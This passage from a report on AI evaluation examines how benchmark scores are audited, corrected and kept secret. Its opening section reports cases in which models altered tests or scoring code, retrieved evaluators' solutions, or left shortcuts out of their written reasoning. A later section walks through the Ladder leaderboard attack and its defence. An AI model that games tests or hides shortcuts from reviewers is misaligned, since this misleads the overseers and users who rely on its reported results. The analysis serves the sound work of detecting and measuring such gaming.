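### Reading what the model did

When an AI agent takes a test, software can save a transcript of the agent's commands, their results and often its written reasoning. The score usually depends only on whether the final result passes a check. A reviewer can read the transcript to find out whether the agent did the task or found a way around it.

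The cases that NIST collected in 2025 include METR's findings that models had changed the tests or the scoring code, or obtained the solution that the evaluator used to check their work. From the score alone, these runs would look like any other success.

The reviewer then has to decide how to score the exploited runs. If a model passes 60% of its tasks but exploited a loophole in a tenth of those passes, counting the exploited runs as failures lowers its score to 54%. That may be too harsh, since the model might have solved some of those tasks without the loophole. The evaluator can close the loophole and run those tasks again. If the model now solves half of them, its score is 57%. Scale AI did something similar when it blocked a website where models had been finding answers (see section 1), though blocking a whole site can also remove information that models could use legitimately.

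Reviewers will miss some exploits, especially if they rely on the model's written reasoning. By the end of Google's accidental training run (see section 6), someone reading only the reasoning would have missed about 36% of the model's shortcuts. At that detection rate, about 16% of the passes in the example would really be exploits, and the model's corrected score would be about 51%. Reading the commands as well as the reasoning should catch more, since a model can leave a shortcut out of its reasoning but still has to run the commands that carry it out.

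Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic found a way to measure cheating without reading every transcript. They built versions of common benchmarks that are impossible to pass honestly, so any pass is evidence of cheating. NIST reports that some leading models cheated in most cases, and that more capable models generally cheated more often. The models tested are at least a year old, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

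An evaluator can't subtract such a rate from an ordinary benchmark score, because a model that can solve a task has less reason to cheat on it, and many tasks have no loophole the model can find. Cheating could still have a large effect on a ranking. If every task had a loophole, a model that could honestly solve 70% of them and never cheated would score 70%, while a weaker model that could solve 50% but cheated on three fifths of the rest would score 80%. NIST also raises this fairness concern, noting that loopholes in effect penalize models that keep to the intent of the instructions.

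Outsiders can rarely do this kind of review. Epoch AI lets anyone read logs of models working on the public problems in FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard mathematics. But only 12 of the 338 problems are public, and publishing logs for the others would reveal the questions. Developers usually don't share transcripts of tests they run on their own models.

### Auditing the test itself

The test may be wrong even if the model behaved perfectly. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours. The model can run code while it works, then submits a short program that returns its answer. The model gets one point if its answer matches the answer key and none otherwise, so an error in the key affects the score.

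Epoch AI released a corrected version in June 2026. The table uses the counts in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (Epoch AI, 2026), and the original totals are calculated from them.

| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4, the hardest | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 |

Epoch found errors in 147 of the 350 FrontierMath problems, or 42%. Value the Markets' *Epoch AI Revises FrontierMath Benchmark After Identifying Errors* gives the original estimate as 7% to 10%. Expert mathematicians had written and vetted every problem, so their first checks must have missed many errors. According to Tech Jack Solutions, the later review used AI to flag problems, which people then examined. This is a sensible use of strong models, because a model that keeps disagreeing with the answer key may have found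 a mistake in it. People still need to confirm each mistake, or the evaluator could replace correct answers with errors that several models share.

Models' scores rose across the board after the correction, and the rankings stayed broadly similar, according to Epoch's posts collected in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The old scores had been too low. If a model could solve 60% of the problems, and every error had made the recorded answer wrong, it would have scored about 35% on the old version. The real effect was probably smaller, because some errors may not have changed the answer. Anyone who compares a score from before June 2026 with a later one could mistake the correction for progress.

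An audit's result depends on which items the auditor checks. OpenAI's review of SWE-bench Verified (see section 4) examined problems that one of its models had often failed. That is a good way to find tests that reject correct solutions, but it will mostly miss tests that accept bad ones. Medicare's auditors have the opposite bias, since they look for support for diagnoses CMS paid for, not for illnesses the insurer forgot to report.

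Errors in an old answer key can also help an evaluator look for memorized answers. If a model gives the old, wrong answer to a corrected problem, it may have seen that key, or it may have made the same mistake as the problem's author. Epoch could compare how often different companies' models do this. The comparison would be particularly useful for checking OpenAI's models, because OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of the problems.

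### Looking inside the developer

Some claims are about a company's whole operation, and no set of test transcripts could confirm them. METR has reviewed several such claims by Anthropic, using evidence the public can't see.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's case that there was very little risk of its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models contributing to a catastrophe by acting on their own. Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions, so METR could see what readers of the public version would miss. However, METR acknowledged that its methods at the time would not have worked against a developer trying to game the review.

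In March 2026, METR (2026) published a similar review for Claude Opus 4.6. It again assessed the redactions, and thought Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly. Two months later, METR (2026) was much more critical of a section on whether AI might dangerously speed up AI research, and concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its case. One problem was a survey of how staff used the models, which had a small sample and coarse questions. METR's earlier research had also found that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

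That section contained no redactions for METR to assess. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) explains that Anthropic's argument relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and the survey, and that the company had summarized or left out most of this evidence. METR had seen some of it through other work with Anthropic, but did not review whether the company was right to exclude it. A company can therefore avoid having its redactions judged by leaving evidence out of the report instead of redacting it.

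METR's November 2026 assessment was closer to a real audit, because METR used internal data to make its own estimate of how fast Anthropic's models were improving (see section 7). Anthropic is reasonably concerned that the evidence it redacted would help competitors, and a summary by an outsider who has seen that evidence is more credible than the company's word. Readers still have to trust METR's judgment, because they can't repeat its calculation.

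### What AI auditors cannot demand

The table compares Medicare's audits with the two main ways of checking AI developers' claims.

| | Medicare diagnosis audit | Transcript review of an AI test | METR's reviews of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evidence | CMS draws the sample | Whoever ran the test | METR can ask, but Anthropic decides what to share |
| Access | Insurers have to provide records | Depends on who holds the transcripts | By agreement |
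| Consequence of a bad result | Repayment, and possibly a fraud case | A corrected score or removal from a leaderboard | Public criticism |
| Who pays | The government | The evaluator or the developer | METR, though AI companies have given it access and free use of models |

METR lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners in trial risk assessments. A company can decline the next assessment, so METR has some reason to stay on good terms with it. METR's criticism in May suggests that this incentive hasn't stopped it from speaking out. CMS doesn't have this problem, because an insurer can't take part in Medicare Advantage and refuse an audit.

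A developer that advertises a benchmark score generally has no duty to keep the transcripts for ten years or to let an outsider draw a random sample from them. Governments have gone further on safety. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand information about general-purpose models and test them itself. In November 2026, New York's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the state's new AI safety law. But these powers cover dangers to the public, which would seldom include an inflated score on a programming test.

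AI evaluation also lacks an agreed standard of proof. Medicare coders know which kinds of records can support a diagnosis, but two people reading the same test transcript may disagree about whether a model that looked up a similar problem online was cheating or doing research. Evaluators would need to settle such questions before a test, because a developer can fairly object to a rule it first hears about when it loses points.

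A leaderboard can delete an entry, but the developer keeps whatever the entry earned. By the time an evaluator corrects a score, customers may have chosen the model and investors may have put money into the company. An audit with no penalty therefore lowers the reward, as described in section 2, only to the extent that readers notice the correction.

But legal powers alone wouldn't be enough. CMS had the right to see insurers' records throughout the years when it recovered almost nothing. METR, by contrast, published its assessment of Anthropic's progress in October 2026 by early November.

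Developers could make their scores much easier to check, without any new law, by saving all their transcripts and letting an outside reviewer read a random sample. If the reviewer reads 100 randomly chosen passes and finds no exploits, the share of exploited passes is very probably below 3%. For a model that scores 60%, exploits would then inflate the score by less than 2 points, provided the reviewer can recognize an exploit in the transcript.

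## Keeping test content secret

An audit catches gaming only after a developer has earned the score. An evaluator can also try to prevent gaming by hiding what a developer would need in order to prepare: the questions, the weights, or both. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) traces the idea to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study the whole syllabus if they couldn't tell which part the exam would cover.

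### Hiding the weights

Ederer and colleagues model a worker with two tasks. The employer wants the worker to balance them, but the worker finds one easier, and only the worker knows which. They ask whether the employer should announce in advance what each task pays or decide it by coin toss after the work is done.

Their equations also fit a developer whose model will take a programming test and a medical test. In the simplest version, the coin picks one test, which pays $\beta$ per unit of effort, and the other pays nothing. If the developer works on both subjects at all, its efforts satisfy

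$$a + \lambda b = \frac{\beta}{1+\lambda}, \qquad a - b = \frac{\ln \lambda}{r\beta}.$$

Here $a$ is effort on the easier subject, $b$ is effort on the harder one, $\lambda$ is the cost of a unit of effort on the harder subject relative to the easier one, and $r$ is how strongly the developer dislikes risk. In this invented example, effort on the harder subject costs 20% more per unit.

| Rule | Effort on easier subject | Effort on harder subject |
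|---|---|---|
| Both pay 11 per unit, announced | 11 | 0 |
| Coin toss for 22, developer dislikes risk ($r$ = 0.01) | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| Coin toss for 22, milder dislike ($r$ = 0.002) | 6.8 | 2.7 |
| Coin toss for 22, developer indifferent to risk | 11 | 0 |
| Easier pays 10, harder pays 12, announced | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Under the first rule, the developer ignores the harder subject. Under the coin toss, ignoring it would yield either 242 or nothing, while the more even split in the second row yields either 110 or 92. A developer that dislikes risk therefore works on both subjects, accepting a lower average return to avoid the chance of getting nothing.

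In the last row, openness does better. The harder subject earns 20% more credit, which exactly offsets its extra difficulty, so the developer is willing to divide its effort equally and no one has to take a risk. But the evaluator has to know which subject this developer finds harder. If the evaluator let the developer choose between this rule and one that favored the other subject, the developer would choose the rule that gives more credit for its easier subject and work only on that subject.

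Ederer and colleagues prove that an open rule is better than the coin toss if the evaluator knows which task is easier, if the worker barely minds risk, or if the evaluator cares too little about balance. An open rule is also generally better if both tasks are equally hard. They compare only simple rules that pay a fixed rate per unit. In theory, a more complicated open rule could always do better than the coin toss, though workers might not understand it.

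The conditions may not hold for AI developers. A company that gains only by coming first may accept the risk of training a model that is much stronger in one subject, since it could win if that subject happens to carry more weight. The theoretical model also assumes that all effort is real work. If a developer can do test-only preparation for both subjects, hiding the weights may just spread that preparation more evenly.

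Secrecy can also discourage people from working at all. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) finds that a school should announce exactly what a test will cover when its pupils find learning hard. Say a test covers 10 of 100 topics, and knowing a tested topic is worth 1 to a pupil. If the school keeps the choice secret, each topic is worth 0.1 on average. A pupil who sees the effort of learning a topic as equal to 0.05 will learn all 100, but one who sees it as equal to 0.3 will learn none. If the school announces the 10 topics, both pupils will learn only those 10, so the second pupil will learn more and the first will learn less.

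### Random scoring

An evaluator can also publish its rule but leave part of the result to chance. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives an example in which half of all applicants are qualified. Acceptance is worth 1 to every applicant, and an unqualified applicant gives up 0.5 to imitate a qualified one. The evaluator can't raise its bar to allow for this, as the school in Section 2 could, because the qualified applicants already have the highest possible mark. Under any rule that leaves nothing to chance, the evaluator accepts everyone or no one, and is right half the time.

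Now the evaluator promises to accept everyone with the high mark and half of those without it. Imitation raises an unqualified applicant's chance of acceptance by 0.5, which only just covers the cost, so none of them do it. The evaluator judges all the qualified applicants and half of the unqualified ones correctly, for an accuracy of 75%.

The promise is hard to keep because, once nobody is imitating, the evaluator could reach 100% by rejecting everyone with the low mark. Applicants who expect this will start imitating again. Braverman and Garg prove that every random rule that beats the best fixed rule has this weakness, at least under their assumptions about how much effort imitation takes. There may also be legal objections to treating identical applicants differently, and few people would want a safety regulator to approve half of the unsafe systems.

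Braverman and Garg suggest that noisier information may be easier to commit to than a random decision. In AI evaluation, a practical way to add this noise would be to draw each test at random from a large bank of questions. The evaluator could publish how it draws the questions without revealing which ones a model will face.

### When applicants guess wrong

Secrecy can make a rule less accurate if the evaluator has planned for people's responses. The school in Section 2 set its bar at 150 books to admit the families that started with more than 100. If it keeps the bar secret and families guess that it is 120, a family with 110 books will buy ten more and be turned away, although the school wanted to admit its child.

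*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) calls the increase in errors from hiding a classifier the "price of opacity" and gives a condition under which it is always positive. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) finds that when people infer the current rule from past ones, hiding it can increase the number of mistakes an evaluator makes in the worst case. Both results are about hiding the rule for accepting people, so they support publishing a benchmark's passing score more strongly than they support publishing its questions.

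### Learning a hidden test from its scores

A developer can learn about secret answers by submitting guesses and looking at the scores. Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning contests, gives participants the test data but not the correct answers. Its public leaderboard scores each submission on part of the data, and Kaggle uses the rest for the final ranking.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack on such a leaderboard that requires no knowledge of the subject. For yes-or-no questions, it works like this:

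1. Submit many sets of random guesses.
2. Keep the sets that score at least 50%.
3. For each question, submit the answer that most of the kept sets gave.

Each kept set of answers agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote combines these small advantages. With 4,000 hidden answers and 1,000 random submissions, the final entry should score about 61% on the test but 50% on new questions.

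Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, reveals a new score only when it is clearly better than the participant's previous best:

1. Calculate the new submission's error rate on the hidden answers.
2. If it is lower than the best so far by more than a set margin, round it to the nearest multiple of the margin, publish it and make it the new best.
3. Otherwise, show the old best again.

In symbols,

$$R_t = \begin{cases} [\ell_t]_\eta & \text{if } \ell_t < R_{t-1} - \eta,\\ R_{t-1} & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

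where $\ell_t$ is the error rate of submission $t$, $R_t$ is the published figure, $\eta$ is the margin, and the square brackets stand for rounding. With a margin of 1 percentage point and a previous best of 20%, a submission with an error rate of 19.4% gets the reply "20%" again. One with 18.2% gets "18%".

The Ladder works because most of its replies reveal almost nothing. Error rates can't fall below zero, so with a margin of 1 percentage point a participant can see only about 100 improvements, however many times they submit. Someone guessing at random will improve their score by luck a few times early on, then see the same number repeatedly.

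Blum and Hardt prove that, with a suitable margin, the published best will very probably differ from the true best by no more than a constant times

$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

after $k$ submissions scored on $n$ hidden answers. On an ordinary leaderboard, their attack can produce an error that grows with $\sqrt{k/n}$. Going from 10 submissions to 1,000 would therefore multiply the error by ten on the ordinary leaderboard, but raise the Ladder's bound by only about 13% if there are 4,000 hidden answers. The bound itself is loose. Leaving out the constant, it is about 16 percentage points for 1,000 submissions.

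The Ladder did much better than that in a simulated attack with 4,000 hidden answers. Blum and Hardt used a version that calculates the margin for each submission as one standard error of the difference between that submission and the previous best. The attack badly distorted Kaggle's usual scores, but the Ladder's scores stayed within the range that luck alone would produce.

They then reran a real Kaggle contest on judging photographs, with 1,785 submissions from 200 teams. The Ladder's ranking was almost the same as Kaggle's, because there was little score inflation to remove. The leading entries did slightly worse on the public leaderboard than on the data held back for the final ranking, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Participants may have been doing something like the Ladder themselves by keeping a change only when it clearly helped.

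A participant with several accounts can get around the limit. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of hidden answers needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. An AI leaderboard would therefore have to treat all of a company's private variants (see section 5) as one participant. The Ladder also hides small real improvements, and it can't help if the developer has the answer key and can run the test itself.

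### Private questions and a public design

Truong and colleagues recommend secret content and a public design, in the terms introduced in section 1. Outsiders could then judge whether a test measures the right thing without seeing its questions. Their case studies include one traditional exam and several AI benchmarks:

| Test | What is secret | What is public | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | Live questions | What the test measures, and studies of how well scores predict college grades | AI models can retain questions far better than pupils can |
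| NIST's Face Recognition Vendor Test | Test images, often even after the evaluation | Methods, error rates and differences between demographic groups | Limited detail about the tasks |
| Scale AI's SEAL | Questions and scoring thresholds | Broad subjects and general method | Scale AI also supplies training data to developers |
| Stanford's HELM | Almost nothing, apart from some medical items | Prompts, models' answers and scoring code | Developers can train on the questions |

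NIST comes closest to what they recommend, and it has two advantages that a private AI benchmark may lack. It is a government body with no commercial stake in the results, and companies hand over their algorithms for testing. An evaluator of a commercial language model usually has to send its questions to the developer's computers, where the company can log them (see section 4). Scale AI tries to limit this by excluding models that may already have seen its prompts. An evaluator could also use each question only once, which is expensive, or get a contractual promise that the developer won't keep the questions, which is hard to check.

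Truong and colleagues also worry about conflicts of interest. A company that sells training data and runs a secret test might give its clients examples that resemble the test, even by accident. Its clients' models would then score higher, and outsiders couldn't see why. HELM avoids this problem because anyone can inspect it, but that openness also lets models memorise it.

Their argument for secrecy rests mostly on theory and these cases. The effects measured in section 4 are smaller. Leading models did about as well on new arithmetic problems as on public ones, and private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones. Secrecy is probably most valuable for difficult questions, where memorised answers can raise scores the most.

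### The dispute over FrontierMath

The independence of a secret test depends on who can see it. In early 2025, many of the mathematicians who had written problems for Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark learned that OpenAI had paid for it and could see most of the content. They had signed agreements to keep the problems confidential. According to The Decoder's *openai quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, most had believed that only Epoch would use their work.

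Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* reports that OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems, and had both the problems and their solutions except for a holdout set. Epoch could test any company's models but needed OpenAI's written consent to share the problems with anyone else. Epoch also needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement, and received it only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model with a record FrontierMath score.

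The LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* quotes a reply from Epoch saying that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. OpenAI denied using them to guide the development of o3. There is no public evidence that it did, but outsiders had no way to check.

OpenAI could also have benefited without training on any of the problems. A comment on *some lessons from the openai frontiermath debacle* points out that a company that can run a private test whenever it likes can use the scores to improve its models faster. This is the problem the Ladder is meant to solve, except that a company with the answer key gets an exact score every time.

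As its main safeguard, Epoch planned to give OpenAI the questions but not the solutions for a set of 50 problems. The economist Paul Romer objected in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that a real holdout would consist of problems nobody at OpenAI had seen. The objection is strong because OpenAI could easily afford to pay mathematicians to solve all 50. The set is also small. If a model can solve a quarter of the problems, its scores on the holdout and on the other problems could differ by about 13 points by chance alone.

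Later results didn't settle the matter. Crouse reports in *OpenAI's o3* that o3 did worse in Epoch's own tests than OpenAI had suggested in its announcement, and came third behind two other OpenAI models. Access to the problems might explain the gap, but so might a different version of the model, more computing time or a different selection of problems.

Epoch admitted that it should have been more open with its contributors. It promised to tell them about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to publish the same information. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the benchmark's current page, discloses OpenAI's funding and its exclusive access to some of the problems. Disclosure has improved, but OpenAI still has an advantage over its competitors.

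Secrecy also made the benchmark's many errors (see section 9) harder to find. Outsiders could have spotted very few of them, since only 12 problems are public. They can't use those 12 to check for inflation either, because a model's score on so few problems has a margin of error of up to 28 points.

### Tests that renew their questions

An evaluator can keep questions secret until the test is over and then publish everything. First Proof, a project that tests AI on research mathematics, does this with a new batch of problems each time. In early October, it gave five AI systems 24 hours each to work on the ten problems in its third batch (First Proof, 2026). Thirty experts met that week to grade the anonymised solutions. On October 14, First Proof published the problems, the human and AI solutions, the referees' reports and the system logs. It plans another batch for January 2027.

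Developers had almost no time to prepare for these particular problems, and anyone can now look for mistakes in the grading. But writing new problems for each batch is expensive, and a score based on only ten problems is noisy. The best system solved nine, two more than in the previous batch. That could reflect progress, luck or easier problems. An evaluator could compare the difficulty of batches by reusing a few secret problems from one to the next, but would then have to leave those problems unpublished.

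A benchmark can also avoid needing a secret answer key by using problems that nobody has solved. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that checks every step of a proof. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four models solved none.

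A developer that prepares for this test by solving the problems has done useful mathematics. But it could still inflate its score by spending millions of dollars to find a solution and then training its next model to recall it within the $300 budget. The method also works only where a computer can check an answer that no human has found, which rules out most medical advice and most writing.

### Hidden prompts in safety tests

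Safety evaluators can use hidden prompts to check whether a model has learned to refuse only familiar requests. If the model refuses 99% of the public harmful prompts but 91% of equally difficult hidden ones, training on the public set has probably inflated its score by about 8 points. Evaluators who report both figures let readers measure the inflation directly.

This check won't catch a developer that makes its model more cautious in general, because the model will refuse more of the hidden prompts too. The hidden set also needs harmless requests that look dangerous, so that the evaluator can calculate both refusal rates described in section 6. If only the harmful prompts were secret, a developer could make the model more cautious and then train it to answer the harmless prompts that are public.

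Safety prompts may also be harder to keep secret than mathematics problems. Developers watch for dangerous requests to catch misuse, so a sudden run of questions about poisons and explosives is more likely to attract their attention than a run of algebra questions. An evaluator can avoid this if the developer lets it run the model on computers that the developer can't monitor. If anyone can download the model's weights, the evaluator can do this without asking the developer.
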